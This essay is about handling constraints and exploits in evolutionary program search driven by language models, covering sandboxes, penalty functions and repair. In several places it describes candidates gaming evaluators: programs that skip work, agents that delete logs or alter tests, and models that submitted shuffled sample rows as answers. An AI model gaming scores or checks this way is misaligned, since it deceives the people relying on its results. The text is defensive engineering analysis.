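A loop can enforce a frozen region more directly by pasting the editable block from the model's edited file into a fresh copy of the original program and running that copy. Edits anywhere else then have no effect. This protects the text of the locked code, but not necessarily its behaviour. In Python, code inside the block can replace a function outside it while the program is running. Code that computes the score or checks a safety requirement should therefore run in a separate process, with files that the candidate can't write to.

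Static checks, which inspect a program without running it, can block some of these routes. Google Cloud tells users to parse each candidate into a syntax tree, a structured form of the code, and reject it if it uses functions such as `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` or `setattr`. The first two run text as code, and the others look up or change parts of a program by name. All four can hide an operation from a scan, because its name need not appear in the source. The filter will also reject harmless programs, since `getattr` has many ordinary uses.

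A list of permitted operations is stricter than a list of forbidden ones. It works well for a short function that only does arithmetic, such as the bin-packing rule or the cache policy. But a coding agent has to open files, start programs and run code it has just written, so a useful list of permitted operations would include most of the operations needed to cause harm.

Candidates that pass the static checks can go through further tests in stages, each requiring more computation than the last, and only those that pass one stage continue to the next. Poudel and colleagues first checked that each program was valid Python and that its imports worked, and nearly all passed. They then ran the programs on a small part of the benchmark, and the 30–40% that scored at least 45 went on to a larger test. In the 1,500-iteration run, about 12% of the model's proposals reached the archive. The researchers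 estimate that staging reduced computation by a factor of eight.

The same arrangement can reduce harm if the builder also orders the stages by how much damage a bad candidate could do in each. Cheng and colleagues suggest moving from simple cost models to simulators, then emulators and finally the real system. They propose this order for speed and accuracy, but it also keeps most bad candidates from reaching the real system.

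However, a stage blocks only the problems it checks for. A minimum score of 45 removes weak programs but lets through an exploit that scores 96. The corrected cache evaluator therefore checks the output at every stage. A small first test also limits computing time more than it limits harm. An agent can delete a log on its first task, so running it on 2% of the benchmark may be as dangerous as running it on the whole benchmark.

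### Safe optimisation

The cache exploits wasted the researchers' time and nearly lost them a good result, but no evaluation damaged anything. Safe optimisation deals with problems where evaluations can do damage. *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) defines such a problem by adding a safety value, a threshold h and a safety budget to the usual search for a high score. An evaluation is unsafe if the candidate's safety value is below h. The run ends when unsafe evaluations exhaust the budget, even if computing time remains.

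A search is therefore judged by its number of unsafe evaluations as well as its best score. An algorithm that finds a somewhat worse answer with fewer unsafe evaluations may be the better choice. Kim and colleagues give the example of a search for electrical stimulation settings to treat rats with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting could harm the animal's rehabilitation. The budget for unsafe evaluations was zero in that case, but it might be higher in an experiment with a few spare machines.

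An algorithm can keep the count low only by predicting which candidates are unsafe. Violation avoidance, which Kaji, Ikeda and Kita proposed in 2009, is a simple way to add this prediction to an evolutionary algorithm. It finds the evaluated candidate closest to the new one. If that neighbour was unsafe, it discards the new candidate and generates another.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at an untested point and how uncertain the prediction is. It starts from at least one point known to be safe and assumes a limit L on how quickly the safety value can change with distance. It treats a new point x as safe if there is a known safe point x' for which

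l(x') − L·d(x', x) ≥ h.

Here l(x') is a cautious estimate of the safety value at x', and d is the distance between the points. Suppose l(x') is 10, h is 4 and the safety value can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance. The value cannot drop below 4 within three units of x', so every point in that range counts as safe. Evaluating these points may reveal more safe points and so expand the known safe region.

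Kim and colleagues compared six algorithms. Two were versions of the same evolutionary algorithm, one with violation avoidance and one that ignored safety. The other four used Gaussian processes. These were SafeOpt, the related Safe-UCB, and modified versions of both that do not need L. The researchers tested the algorithms on two functions of two variables, one with a single peak and one with four, and used the score as the safety value too. The top 5% of points were safe on the single-peaked function, and the top 35% or 25% were safe on the four-peaked one. Each run had 100 evaluations and started from two or ten safe points, with 20 runs for each setting.

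On the single-peaked function, violation avoidance did little better than ignoring safety. Starting with ten safe points instead of two reduced the number of unsafe evaluations for three of the four Gaussian-process methods, because it gave them a better model of the function. But it increased the number for both evolutionary algorithms, because their population size equalled the number of starting points and the larger populations explored more.

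The extra exploration helped the evolutionary algorithms on the four-peaked function. With ten starting points divided between two of the lower peaks and only 25% of the space safe, they found better scores than the Gaussian-process methods, but they also made more unsafe evaluations than all of those methods except modified Safe-UCB. With a safety budget of zero, violation avoidance did very badly because an early unsafe evaluation ended its run, and the modified Gaussian-process methods did best. On the single-peaked function with a zero budget, only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB converged efficiently, and they had the advantage of being given L. When all the starting points lay on an isolated peak, none of the six algorithms found the highest peak.

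Kim and colleagues conclude that evolutionary algorithms are not safe optimisers in general, but could become safe if they screened candidates before evaluating them. A later paper, *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024), supports this for numerical problems. It modifies CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and adjusts the distribution based on the results. The modified version estimates L from recent evaluations and moves each new candidate to the nearest point in the estimated safe region before running it.

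On test functions with five variables, it made no unsafe evaluations in over 75% of runs. With 20 variables, it made some in the early iterations on two of the functions, probably because it had too little data to estimate L. In longer runs with a simpler constraint, the median number of unsafe evaluations was zero on every function. But the search progressed more slowly, and in one case it needed almost twice as many evaluations. Violation avoidance again did little to reduce unsafe evaluations.

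### Safe starting points and smoothness for programs

These methods assume a safe starting point, and a search over agents usually has one in the agent already in use. But Uchida and colleagues also assume that measuring the safety value twice gives the same answer, whereas an agent may act differently each time it runs. If it completes 100 runs without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Safe runs on ordinary tasks are even weaker evidence that the agent is safe on unusual ones.

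The smoothness assumption causes more trouble. Suppose a safe program x' has an unsafe neighbour at distance d. The safety value falls from s(x') to below h over that distance, so L must be greater than (s(x') − h)/d. SafeOpt treats points as safe up to a distance of (s(x') − h)/L from x', which is therefore less than the distance to its nearest unsafe neighbour.

An unsafe program can differ from a safe one by only a few characters. In the cache study, deleting a five-character slice changed a policy that kept 12% of the tokens into one that kept them all. Changing one character in a path may make a program that cleans up temporary files delete the logs instead. In that case, if distance is the number of changed characters, the safe region contains only the starting program.

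A distance based on what programs do might work better than one based on their text. The builder would then have to show that nearby programs are about equally safe, including those the search has not yet run. The safety value would also have to be a graded number, but several of the requirements on a coding agent give only a yes or no. Uchida and colleagues leave discontinuous safety functions to future work. The 2021 survey by Kim and colleagues describes methods that handle yes-or-no outcomes by training a classifier to predict whether a candidate is safe. Two of these methods were designed to avoid crashes in simulations. The classifier needs examples of failures, which is acceptable when a failure is a crashed simulation but much less so when it is a leaked customer database.

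Counting unsafe evaluations carries over to programs more easily than the algorithms do. A builder can set a limit on unsafe evaluations before the run, stop the run when it reaches that limit, and report the count with the final score. This requires recording what each candidate did during its evaluation, including candidates that the loop rejected. Otherwise, a run that discarded 20 harmful agents and kept a good one looks the same as a run that never produced a harmful agent.

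### What a sandbox does and does not replace

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can run without reaching real files, accounts or networks. Bad candidates do no harm there, so the loop doesn't have to predict which ones are bad before running them. This works even when similar programs behave very differently. An agent that deletes the logs in a disposable copy of the system is still infeasible, but evaluating it is safe because the loop can record the violation, reject the agent and restore the copy.

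Sandboxing only prevents harm that passes through something the sandbox controls. A sandbox with an open network connection doesn't stop an agent from sending out the data it can read. Shared computing resources and paid services need their own limits. With AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud, users run the candidates on their own systems and must provide these protections themselves. Google Cloud tells them to stop each evaluation after at most 30 minutes, which limits the damage from an endless loop but not from a quick deletion.

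A sandbox also doesn't replace the check. If it blocks a forbidden network request without recording the attempt, the candidate can still score well and enter the archive. It will then make the same request when it runs outside the sandbox. The loop should count the blocked attempt as a violation, even though it did no harm. A sandbox around the whole evaluation doesn't protect the score either, because the candidate can change the tests that run alongside it. The evaluator needs to run outside the candidate's sandbox, or at least in a part the candidate cannot write to.

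A sandboxed test also needs a realistic environment to be informative. An agent that finds no customer data in the sandbox can't leak any, so a clean test is little evidence of how it would handle real data. A builder can add fake customer records and watch where they go.

Some requirements can't be enforced by blocking an action. A sandbox can stop an agent from altering its tests, but it can't ensure that the agent's written report is truthful or control how often the agent refuses harmful requests. Checking these requirements means running the agent, and the search then needs a rule for how a violation affects the agent's chance of becoming a parent.

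## Penalty functions

The most common way to handle constraints in evolutionary computation is the penalty function, which lowers the score of any candidate that breaks a constraint. The algorithm then selects parents using the adjusted scores. Nothing else in the algorithm has to change, because the penalty turns a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, traces the method to work by Courant in the 1940s.

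The penalised score is

p(x) = f(x) − r·φ(x).

The penalty coefficient r is a positive number, and a candidate that violates a constraint loses r points per unit of violation. Feasible candidates keep their scores. At r = 410, a program that leaves out 1% of its work (a violation of 0.01) loses 4.1 points.

This is an exterior penalty, which applies only outside the feasible region. An interior penalty grows without limit as a candidate approaches the boundary from inside, so it needs a feasible starting point. Coello Coello gives this as the main reason evolutionary algorithms avoid interior penalties, since finding any feasible solution can be very hard. A loop that starts from a working agent already has a feasible point, but an interior penalty only works if the search moves in small steps. One edit can raise an agent's cost from $8 to $40 per problem, skipping the costs just under a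 $10 limit where the penalty would rise steeply.

### Six candidates at four prices

The table gives the penalised scores of the six candidates at four values of r.

| r | A | B | C | D | E | F | Order |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 50 | 100 | 96 | 107 | 115 | 450.5 | 59.5 | E, D, C, A, B, F |
| 410 | 100 | 96 | 99.8 | 7 | 94.1 | 55.9 | A, C, B, E, F, D |
| 1,000 | 100 | 96 | 88 | −170 | −490 | 50 | A, B, C, F, D, E |
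| 5,000 | 100 | 96 | 8 | −1,370 | −4,450 | 10 | A, B, F, C, D, E |

E falls below A only when 500 − 0.99r is less than 100, which happens when r exceeds about 404. At r = 410, A, the correct program, ranks first, and C, the near miss, is a close second. But E, which skips 99% of its work, still outranks F, which skips 1%, so a loop that kept the top four would keep E and discard F. F overtakes E only when r reaches about 449.

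If the exploit had scored 1,000, its penalised score at r = 410 would be 594, the highest of the candidates. Putting it back below A would require an r above 909, which would lower C to about 90, behind B. An exploit that scored 10,000 would require an r above 10,000, which would lower C to −92. Raising r to penalise the worst candidate also makes the near miss less likely to become a parent, although the graded penalty was meant to keep near misses.

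The builder therefore has to set r based on the largest score that any violation can earn. When the score is a known formula over a limited range of numbers, the builder can often work out a bound. In open-ended code search, the bound is unknown. Nothing about A, B, C or D suggests that a program could score 500, and a measure such as speed has no obvious ceiling once a program can skip the work.

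Some scores have a ceiling. If f is the share of tests passed, it cannot exceed 1. If a yes-or-no check then sets φ to 1 for each violator, any r above 1 puts every violator below every feasible candidate. A builder can also impose a ceiling by clipping the score. Clipping scores at 200 would reduce the r needed to put E below A from 404 to 101, but it would hide any genuine improvement beyond 200.

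### When a finite penalty is enough

Let f* be the best feasible score. The penalised optimum is the true one if f(x) − rφ(x) is below f* for every infeasible x. Rearranged, the condition is

r > (f(x) − f*)/φ(x) for every infeasible x.

Mathematicians call a penalty that meets this condition with a finite r *exact*. Among the six candidates, the ratio is 404 for E, 400 for C, 100 for D and negative for F. C beats A by only eight points, but its violation is so small that it nearly sets the threshold.

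Zheng (2024), in *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, derived the threshold that the penalty weight r must exceed for a family of problems on bit strings. In one of them, the string should have as many ones as possible, but at least ε zeros. Zheng's threshold is 1/(ε + 1 − ⌈ε⌉), where ⌈ε⌉ is ε rounded up. With ten bits and ε = 3, the best feasible string has seven ones. A string with eight ones is one zero short, so any r above 1 puts its score below the feasible optimum. Setting ε = 2.1 allows exactly the same strings, because zeros come in whole numbers, but the string with eight ones is now only 0.1 short, so r must exceed 10. At r = 5, that string's penalised score is 7.5, which is higher than the best feasible score of 7, so the penalised optimum violates the constraint.

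The scale of φ therefore matters as much as r. Deleting logs incurs a much smaller penalty when the test for it is one of 20 in the suite than when it is one of two.

Zheng also proved that when r is above the threshold, a simple search that flips one bit at a time never leaves the feasible region once it has entered, and that its expected time to reach the optimum grows no faster than n ln n for strings of n bits. A sufficient r also exists for programs if their scores are finite, because a model can write only finitely many programs within a length limit, but calculating it would require knowing the best exploit in advance.

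Squaring the violation, as many classical formulas do, can remove the guarantee. Suppose the task is to maximise x subject to x ≤ 1. The penalised score x − r(x − 1)² peaks at x = 1 + 1/(2r), which is 1.05 for r = 10 and 1.005 for r = 100. No finite r moves the peak to 1, whereas any r above 1 does so if the violation is not squared. A squared penalty on a spending limit would thus favour agents that overspend slightly.

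Coello Coello describes a "minimum penalty rule", which sets the penalty just above the level at which infeasible solutions stop being optimal. Following the rule requires knowing where the feasible region ends, and in many problems the only way to find out is to run a simulator.

### Static, dynamic, adaptive and death penalties

The r in the table is a **static** penalty, because it stays the same throughout the run. Homaifar and colleagues refined this by dividing violations into levels, with a separate coefficient for each constraint at each level, to balance the constraints individually. Levels also ease the conflict between C and E. With r = 410 for violations up to 0.05 and r = 10,000 above that, C keeps its 99.8 points while E drops to −9,400. However, the method needs many parameters (30 for six constraints with two levels each, by Coello Coello's count), and values that suit one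 problem rarely suit another.

A **dynamic** penalty raises the coefficient during the run. Joines and Houck used r = (C·t)^α, where t is the generation number, C is 0.5 and α is 1 or 2. With α = 2, r is 25 in generation 10 and 2,500 in generation 100. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello (2011) explain in *Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization* that mild penalties at first let the algorithm explore and find the feasible region, and severe ones later preserve the feasible solutions it has found. In practice, the results were very sensitive to the settings, and other researchers' tests usually ended at either an infeasible solution or a feasible one far from the best.

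Runarsson and Yao, in *Stochastic ranking for constrained evolutionary optimization*, explain when such schedules fail. A low early r drives the search towards the best solution to the unconstrained problem, which leads it away from the best feasible solution unless the two are close. An exploit is a clear example of this failure, since a program that skips its work has little in common with a fast program that does it. Under Joines and Houck's schedule with α = 2, r doesn't pass 404 until generation 41. Until then, E ranks first and is the most likely parent. The best program of a run is often only a few steps from the starting one, so 40 generations give E's descendants ample time to fill an archive.

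An **adaptive** penalty sets r from the results of the search, so that nobody has to guess a schedule. Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule looks at the best candidate in each of the last k generations:

- if it was always feasible, divide r by β₁;
- if it was never feasible, multiply r by β₂;
- otherwise leave r alone.

Both factors are above 1, and they differ so that r doesn't cycle through the same values. Suppose β₁ = 3, β₂ = 2 and r starts at 100. E leads at 100, 200 and 400, but A leads at 800. After k generations with feasible leaders, the rule divides r by 3, to 267. If the archive still holds E, or the model generates it again, E leads again.

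This behaviour suits many engineering problems, where the best design lies on the boundary and the search should examine both sides of it. But if the rule forbids deleting logs, the loop reduces the penalty for deleting them after every period of compliance.

Smith, Tate and Coit proposed an adaptive rule that comes closer to solving the problem of the unknown bound. For one constraint and a score to be maximised, it is

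p(x) = f(x) − (B_all − B_feas)·(φ(x)/N)^κ.

B_all is the best score of any candidate so far, B_feas is the best feasible score, and N is the amount of violation at which the user still considers a candidate reasonably close to feasible. Coit and Smith suggested κ = 2. With N = 0.1, C loses 16 points and E loses more than 39,000. If E scored 1,000 instead of 500, its penalty would also grow, and E would still come last.

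The rule has two weaknesses here. First, C's penalty would rise from 16 to 36 points only because another candidate had scored higher by cheating. Second, the rule penalizes exploits with a violation below N too lightly. An exploit that scored 500 with φ = 0.05 would lose 100 points and lead the ranking with 400. Changing a single expected value in a test suite could easily produce a φ that small. Coello Coello adds that the penalty is zero for every candidate when B_all equals B_feas.

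Other researchers multiply the score by a factor instead of subtracting from it. In the simplest version the penalised score is f·(1 − φ), which gives E 5 points and C 105.8. E would need a score above 10,584 to overtake C and rank first. The method assumes positive scores. The bin-packing example in the first section used the negative of the number of bins as its score, so a rule-breaking program with 22 bins and φ = 0.5 would improve from −22 to −11 and beat −19, the best score possible without breaking the rules.

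The **death penalty** rejects every infeasible candidate or gives it the worst possible score. *The Oracle Penalty Method* describes it as an infinite penalty whose main advantage is that it has no parameter to set. Its main drawback is that the search cannot explore the infeasible region, so it is unsuitable for problems where feasible solutions are hard to find. Rahimi and colleagues list many wasted evaluations and a low success rate among its consequences. Both objections matter less in a loop that starts from a feasible agent and makes small changes to it, but C is still lost.

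### Too weak, too strong

A penalty that is too weak lets the search settle in the infeasible region. In a run's logs, the best penalised score keeps rising while the best *feasible* score stays flat. The share of parents that break a constraint grows, and the leading candidate's violation stays at a positive value. The change is usually abrupt when the search finds an exploit. At r = 50, finding E would raise the best penalised score from 115 to 450 in one step.

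When the penalty is too strong, the search can stop at the first feasible point it reaches. According to Coello Coello, a high penalty quickly pushes a population into the interior of the feasible region and prevents it from returning to the boundary, where the optimum often lies. If the feasible region has several separate parts, the population tends to stay in the one it entered first. Runarsson and Yao point out that infeasible solutions can act as bridges between those parts.

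In the logs of such a run, nearly all parents are feasible from early on and the best score stops improving. The same pattern appears when the model no longer generates new ideas. The builder can distinguish the two causes by looking at the discarded candidates. If many of them resemble C, with a better score than the leader and a very small violation, the penalty is probably the cause. If they are infeasible and slower than the leader, a lower r would not have helped.

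A model that rewrites a whole function can in principle jump from one feasible region to another without passing through infeasible candidates in between, so a strong penalty may hinder the search less than it would with random mutation. But Gurkan and colleagues found repetition in chains of model-written mutations, which is a reason not to count on such jumps.

Runarsson and Yao also suggest measuring the balance by checking whether score or violation determined the order of each pair of neighbours in the ranking. At r = 410, the order is A, C, B, E, F, D. A is ranked above C, B above E, and F above D because of violation, while C is above B and E above F because of score. At r = 50, violation determined the order of none of the pairs. For these six candidates, changing r affects the order only between about 79 and 4,800. Below that range the ranking follows score alone, and above it score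 determines only the order of A and B.

These diagnoses require the loop to store f and φ separately. The penalised score of 99.8 could belong to a slow candidate that satisfies the constraints or a fast one that slightly violates them, and a model given only that score in its prompt can't distinguish the two. The method also depends on the check detecting violations. The cache-eviction exploits passed as valid, so their φ was zero and no value of r would have lowered their rank.

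### What loops with language models do

Cheng and colleagues advise giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero. Their supporting experiment tested a slightly different change, an automatic retry in OpenEvolve that sent failed programs back to the model. In a transaction-scheduling task, repairing a program with a syntax error raised the final score by a factor of 1.1. In the table-reordering task, a program that had timed out after 600 seconds ran in 2.6 seconds after the retry and was the best of the run.

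Both cases show that a failed program can be close to a very good one, but not that a penalised score would have rescued it. With a low score, the program might never have become a parent, whereas the retry guaranteed it another attempt.

The study also compared complete frameworks that treat invalid programs differently. ShinkaEvolve lets only correct programs become parents, while OpenEvolve has no such restriction. The paper reports that OpenEvolve gave the best result in nine of 20 cases and ShinkaEvolve in eight. The frameworks also differ in how they choose parents and build prompts, so these results are weak evidence about the restriction's effect, but they suggest that a search can still work when it excludes invalid programs.

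Zhang and colleagues gave invalid output a score of zero, which works as a penalty because valid solutions to their tasks have positive scores. In the bin-packing example, zero would be the best score in the archive.

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a fixed negative reward for cheating. It was used in the reinforcement learning that trained a model to write and revise machine-learning programs, not in the search that later used the model. On hard tasks, small models learned to shuffle the rows of the sample submission supplied with a task and submit the result as their answer. The developers had another model check each program for cheating before it ran. If this judge flagged a program, the system skipped the run and assigned a reward of −0.5. Ordinary rewards lay between 0 and 1, so a flagged program always ranked below one that failed without cheating.

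Skipping the run when a judge flags a candidate for cheating differs from subtracting a penalty, because the score that the cheating would have earned is never computed. The size of the exploit therefore doesn't matter, provided the judge catches it. Skipping the run also prevents harm from an unsafe evaluation. Kuri Morales used a similar rule in a classical algorithm, which ranked infeasible candidates by how many constraints they satisfied and did not compute their scores. On one problem, the first generation contained no feasible candidates and nearly all had the same fitness, so he needed a second algorithm to supply a starting population.

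None of these results isolates the effect of choosing a penalised score, a zero or a fixed negative value. A direct test would run the same loop with each setting on the same tasks and count the feasible improvements that descend from infeasible parents. Until someone reports such a test, the advice to prefer penalised scores rests on a plausible argument and a few examples of rescued programs.

*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues, 2026) combines a finite penalty for timeouts with a strict rule against wrong answers. Its loop rewrites the formal description of a scheduling or design problem so that a solver can find an answer faster. A timeout counts as twice the time limit. Under this rule alone, a version that sometimes times out can still beat one that never does. With a limit of 60 seconds,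 for example, a version that times out once in ten runs and takes five seconds on each of the others totals 165 seconds, while one that takes 18 seconds every time totals 180. The loop also tests each answer against the original description, and a version that returns a wrong one can never become the leading candidate, however fast it is.

### Limits with a price and rules without one

A penalty suits a limit that the builder would be willing to exceed for a sufficient gain. Suppose a builder would pay up to $2 more per problem for one more point on a benchmark. The penalty rate r for spending above the target should then be half a point per dollar. An agent that overspends by $3 and gains four points loses 1.5 of them, which leaves a net gain of 2.5 points, as the builder would want. The unknown bound on the score is not a problem here, because a larger real gain justifies a larger overrun.

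Even then, it can be hard to choose the weights, which set a trade-off between objectives even if no one calculates it. Cheng and colleagues struggled to decide how much load balance to trade for a faster placement algorithm, and settled on equal weights. For table reordering, their score was 0.95 times the cache hit rate plus 0.05/(1 + runtime). Under this formula, reducing the runtime from one second to nearly zero raises the score about as much as adding 2.6 percentage points to the hit rate.

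A penalty is the wrong tool for a safety requirement because a large enough gain in score can offset it. If φ is the share of logs an agent deletes, then at r = 410 deleting one log in a hundred lowers the score by 4.1 points, and any trick that gains five points more than makes up for it. A larger r only raises the gain needed. A builder who would not accept a deleted log for any number of points needs a way to compare candidates that never lets the score offset a violation. Some ranking methods do this without any coefficient.

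Those who favour graded scores can reply that the penalty only steers the search. The builder can still refuse to deploy any agent with φ above zero, whatever its score, and in the meantime the search can learn from candidates like C. One of Cheng and colleagues' runs supports this. The task was to schedule computing jobs cheaply across cloud regions without missing a deadline. Between iterations 5 and 12, the search produced policies that cut costs aggressively and missed deadlines. According to the paper, those failures guided it towards the more balanced policy reached at iteration 63, which cost 17% less than the baseline.

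The reply is convincing when a violation is harmless to test and the check measures it well, as with a missed deadline in a simulator. But if an agent deletes logs or leaks data, keeping it as a parent means running children that may do the same damage. The final filter also cannot recover the effort already put into improving an exploit, and it can reject only what the check detects.

Useful code in a failed program is worth saving. Cheng and colleagues recovered two failed programs by having the loop prompt the model to fix them, but a loop can do this without ranking the broken versions.

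## Repairing candidates that break a constraint

A repair method turns an infeasible candidate into a feasible one before selection compares it with the others. The search then needs no penalty coefficient, because every candidate it ranks has passed the constraint check. Classical algorithms repair candidates with fixed procedures. In a search driven by a language model, the model can attempt the repair when given an error message.

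### Repair by a fixed procedure

Projection moves an infeasible candidate to the nearest feasible point. Suppose an agent can spend at most $10 per problem on two tools, and a candidate allots $8 to one and $6 to the other. Projection takes $2 off each, leaving $6 and $4.

Other problems need their own repair procedures. If a tour visits one city twice and misses another, the missing city can replace one of the duplicates. If a knapsack is too heavy, a greedy procedure can remove the items with the lowest profit per unit of weight until the rest fit. Michalewicz, in *Heuristic Methods for Evolutionary Computation Techniques*, lists both among the problems where repair is relatively easy. But for most scheduling and timetabling problems, repairing a candidate may be as hard as solving the original problem.

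The size of a violation doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to repair. In one of Michalewicz's examples, a knapsack holds 99 units of weight, and two overfull selections have the same profit. One weighs 100 and may consist of five items of 20 each, so repairing it would remove a fifth of the load. The other weighs 105, but removing a single item of weight 6 brings it to exactly 99 and loses little profit, even though its violation φ is six times as large. Similarly, a program that skips half its work because of one wrong loop limit may be easier to fix than one that skips 1% by design.

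Genocop III, a system for numerical problems that Michalewicz describes, repairs a point by moving it towards one already known to be feasible. If s is the infeasible point and r the feasible one, it tries

z = a·s + (1 − a)·r

with a = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, until z is feasible. With a limit of 9, s = 16 and r = 4, the first try gives 10, which is still too high, and the second gives 7. A loop could do something similar with code by undoing a child's edits a few at a time until the check passes. If the parent is feasible, this always ends, because undoing every edit gives back the parent.

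### Storing the repaired version or only its score

After a repair, the algorithm can put the repaired version in the population, which researchers call the Lamarckian approach, or it can keep the original and give it the repaired version's score, which they call the Baldwinian approach. In the tool-cost example, it would store either ($6, $4), or ($8, $6) with the score for ($6, $4). The first name comes from Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on improvements they acquire during life, and the second from Baldwin's idea that what an organism can learn affects its survival without changing what it inherits.

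Michalewicz cites a 1994 finding by Whitley and colleagues that Lamarckian search was often extremely fast. But on some functions it converged to a local optimum while Baldwinian search found the global one.

Orvosh and Davis (1994) tested an algorithm that scored the repaired versions but stored each one with only a small probability. On three combinatorial problems, storing 5% of repairs gave better results than storing all or none. Michalewicz reports that this 5% rule did not hold in many later experiments, where another rate worked better or the rate made no significant difference. For Genocop III, 15% clearly worked best on ten test problems. The best rate seems to depend on the problem, and may change during a run.

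Those experiments used blind operators, but in a loop with a language model, Baldwinian repair would put the original, rule-breaking code in the prompt with a good score beside it. If the constraint is a safety requirement, a builder should therefore store only the repaired version as a possible parent. The original can go into a separate log that people can inspect but that is never included in the model's prompts.

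### Repair compared with sampling again

The simplest alternative to repair is resampling, or discarding the infeasible candidate and generating another from the same parent. Arnold (2011), in *Analysis of a Repair Mechanism for the (1, λ)-ES*, compared the two mathematically for a simple evolution strategy that makes λ random variations of one parent at each step and keeps the best as the next parent. In the problem analyzed, the score rises steadily in one direction, and a single flat boundary limits how far the search can go that way. The repair method projects infeasible points onto that boundary.

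The search generally advanced faster with projection than with resampling, even though projection kept it closer to the boundary, where progress is slower. The difference mattered most when the direction of improvement ran into the boundary at nearly a right angle. In that case, resampling could also make the algorithm shrink its steps until it stopped far from any optimum.

The algorithm lengthens its steps when recent ones point the same way and shortens them when they do not. Steps along the boundary were almost random with resampling, but with projection the selected steps tended to point in the same direction, so they grew if the algorithm's memory of past steps was long enough. For λ = 5, Arnold's formula gave a limit of about 0.5 for the memory setting, where higher values mean a shorter memory. In simulations, the steps grew at 0.4 and collapsed at 0.6.

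A language model has no step size that can collapse, so the strongest argument for projection in this analysis does not apply to it. Candidates still tend to stay near the boundary, however, because repair often produces ones that only just meet the limit, such as an agent that costs $9.99 under a $10 ceiling. If costs vary between runs, such an agent will exceed the ceiling about half the time. A builder can allow for this by repairing to a stricter limit, such as $9.

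### Bounded repair by a language model

The tutorial by Chacón Sartori and colleagues sets out the model's version of repair as an algorithm with a cap of K repair attempts:

1. The loop builds the prompt and samples one answer from the model.
2. A validator checks whether the answer has the required fields, uses the right representation, parses correctly and meets the constraints within a time limit. It stops at the first failure and returns a message about it.
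3. If the answer failed, the loop sends the prompt again, with the failed answer and the message added.
4. The loop stops at the first valid answer, or after K repair attempts. A step therefore uses at most K + 1 samples.
5. If no answer was valid, the loop records the error message for later prompts and keeps the old candidate.

Only a valid answer receives a score. The tutorial recommends specific messages, such as "city 4 duplicated and city 3 missing", because they help the model more than the word "invalid".

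That message comes from a constructed example with five cities. The current tour visits them in the order 0, 2, 3, 4, 1 and has length 9.236. The model proposes 0, 1, 4, 4, 2 and, given the error message, returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is valid and has length 8. A fixed procedure that replaced one of the duplicate 4s with the missing 3 would have produced either 0, 1, 3, 4, 2, with length 10.064, or 0, 1, 4, 3, 2, which is the current tour in reverse. The model's repair changed more than the error required, so it was in effect another mutation and could just as easily have made the tour worse.

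**The cost of repair.** With K = 2, a run of 1,000 steps may need up to 3,000 samples. Suppose 60% of answers are valid, whether they are first attempts or repairs. A step then uses 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 samples on average, and 93.6% of steps produce a valid candidate. That is 0.6 valid candidates per sample, exactly what the loop would get by discarding every failure and sampling again. Repair produces more valid candidates per sample only if it succeeds more often than a first attempt:

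| Success rate of a repair attempt | Samples per step | Steps with a valid candidate | Valid candidates per sample |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 1.68 | 80.4% | 0.48 |
| 60% | 1.56 | 93.6% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 1.48 | 98.4% | 0.66 |

A builder can find the relevant row by logging the success rates of first attempts and repairs separately. Even if repairs succeed less often than first attempts, they may still be worthwhile if they save unusually good candidates. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, an automatic retry rescued two such programs.

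Repair prompts are also longer. If the original prompt has 4,000 tokens and each failure adds 1,000, three attempts use 15,000 input tokens, compared with 12,000 for three fresh samples. Chacón Sartori and colleagues advise capping or summarising the added text. They also treat a high repair rate as a sign that the original prompt isn't steering the model towards valid answers.

For code, checking the constraints can mean running the program, so with K = 2 a single step may run three programs that break a rule. If running such programs can do harm, each run counts towards the limit on unsafe evaluations, even if the last repair succeeds.

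### Three experiments

In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted as Black-Box Evolutionary Optimizers*, Zhao, Cheong and Wen (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 carry out the steps of an evolutionary algorithm to choose a small set of nodes that would spread influence as widely as possible through a network. They defined 15 types of error and classed each as format, critical or moderate. When an answer had a moderate error, such as listing a node twice, the system prompted the model to repair it. For format and critical errors, the system asked for a new answer instead, because these errors could stop the search or corrupt the population.

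When GPT-4 recombined solutions for a network of 433 nodes, 50.0% of its outputs passed the check for moderate errors without repair. Repair fixed another 30.1%, while 19.3% remained flawed and 0.5% were unusable. For mutation, 80.8% passed without repair and repair fixed 14.6%. The system kept solutions with unrepaired moderate errors, since a later step might fix them. In a separate comparison on three networks, the search scored higher on average with repair than without it on all three.

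However, that comparison omits the obvious alternative, a few lines of code that replace duplicate nodes. A conventional evolutionary algorithm that never violated the constraints scored about as well as the one run by the model. Making the request easier also helped more than repair did. On another network, reducing the population in the prompt from 30 solutions to 10 raised the share of candidates that were valid without repair from 51.8% to 93.2%. With 30 solutions, only 78.8% were valid even after repair.

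*Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (Grishina, Liventsev and colleagues, 2025) presents SEIDR, a system for dealing with programs that are nearly correct but fail some tests. SEIDR writes programs, runs them and turns failures into instructions for a model to revise the code. It can use its budget to repair existing programs or to replace them with new ones.

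The researchers tried four settings on 25 programming problems, using Codex and a limit of 1,000 programs per problem. One setting repeatedly repaired a single program, and another wrote up to 1,000 independent programs without repairing any. The other two combined the approaches, keeping the best 10 or 100 programs and generating several revisions of each. Keeping 10 worked best, solving 19 problems in Python and 17 in C++. PushGP, a classical genetic programming system, solved 17. Repair alone did worse than the other settings, which the researchers attribute to too little exploration. *Fully Autonomous Programming with Large Language Models (2023)*, the first report on SEIDR, reached the same conclusion about mixing repair with replacement.

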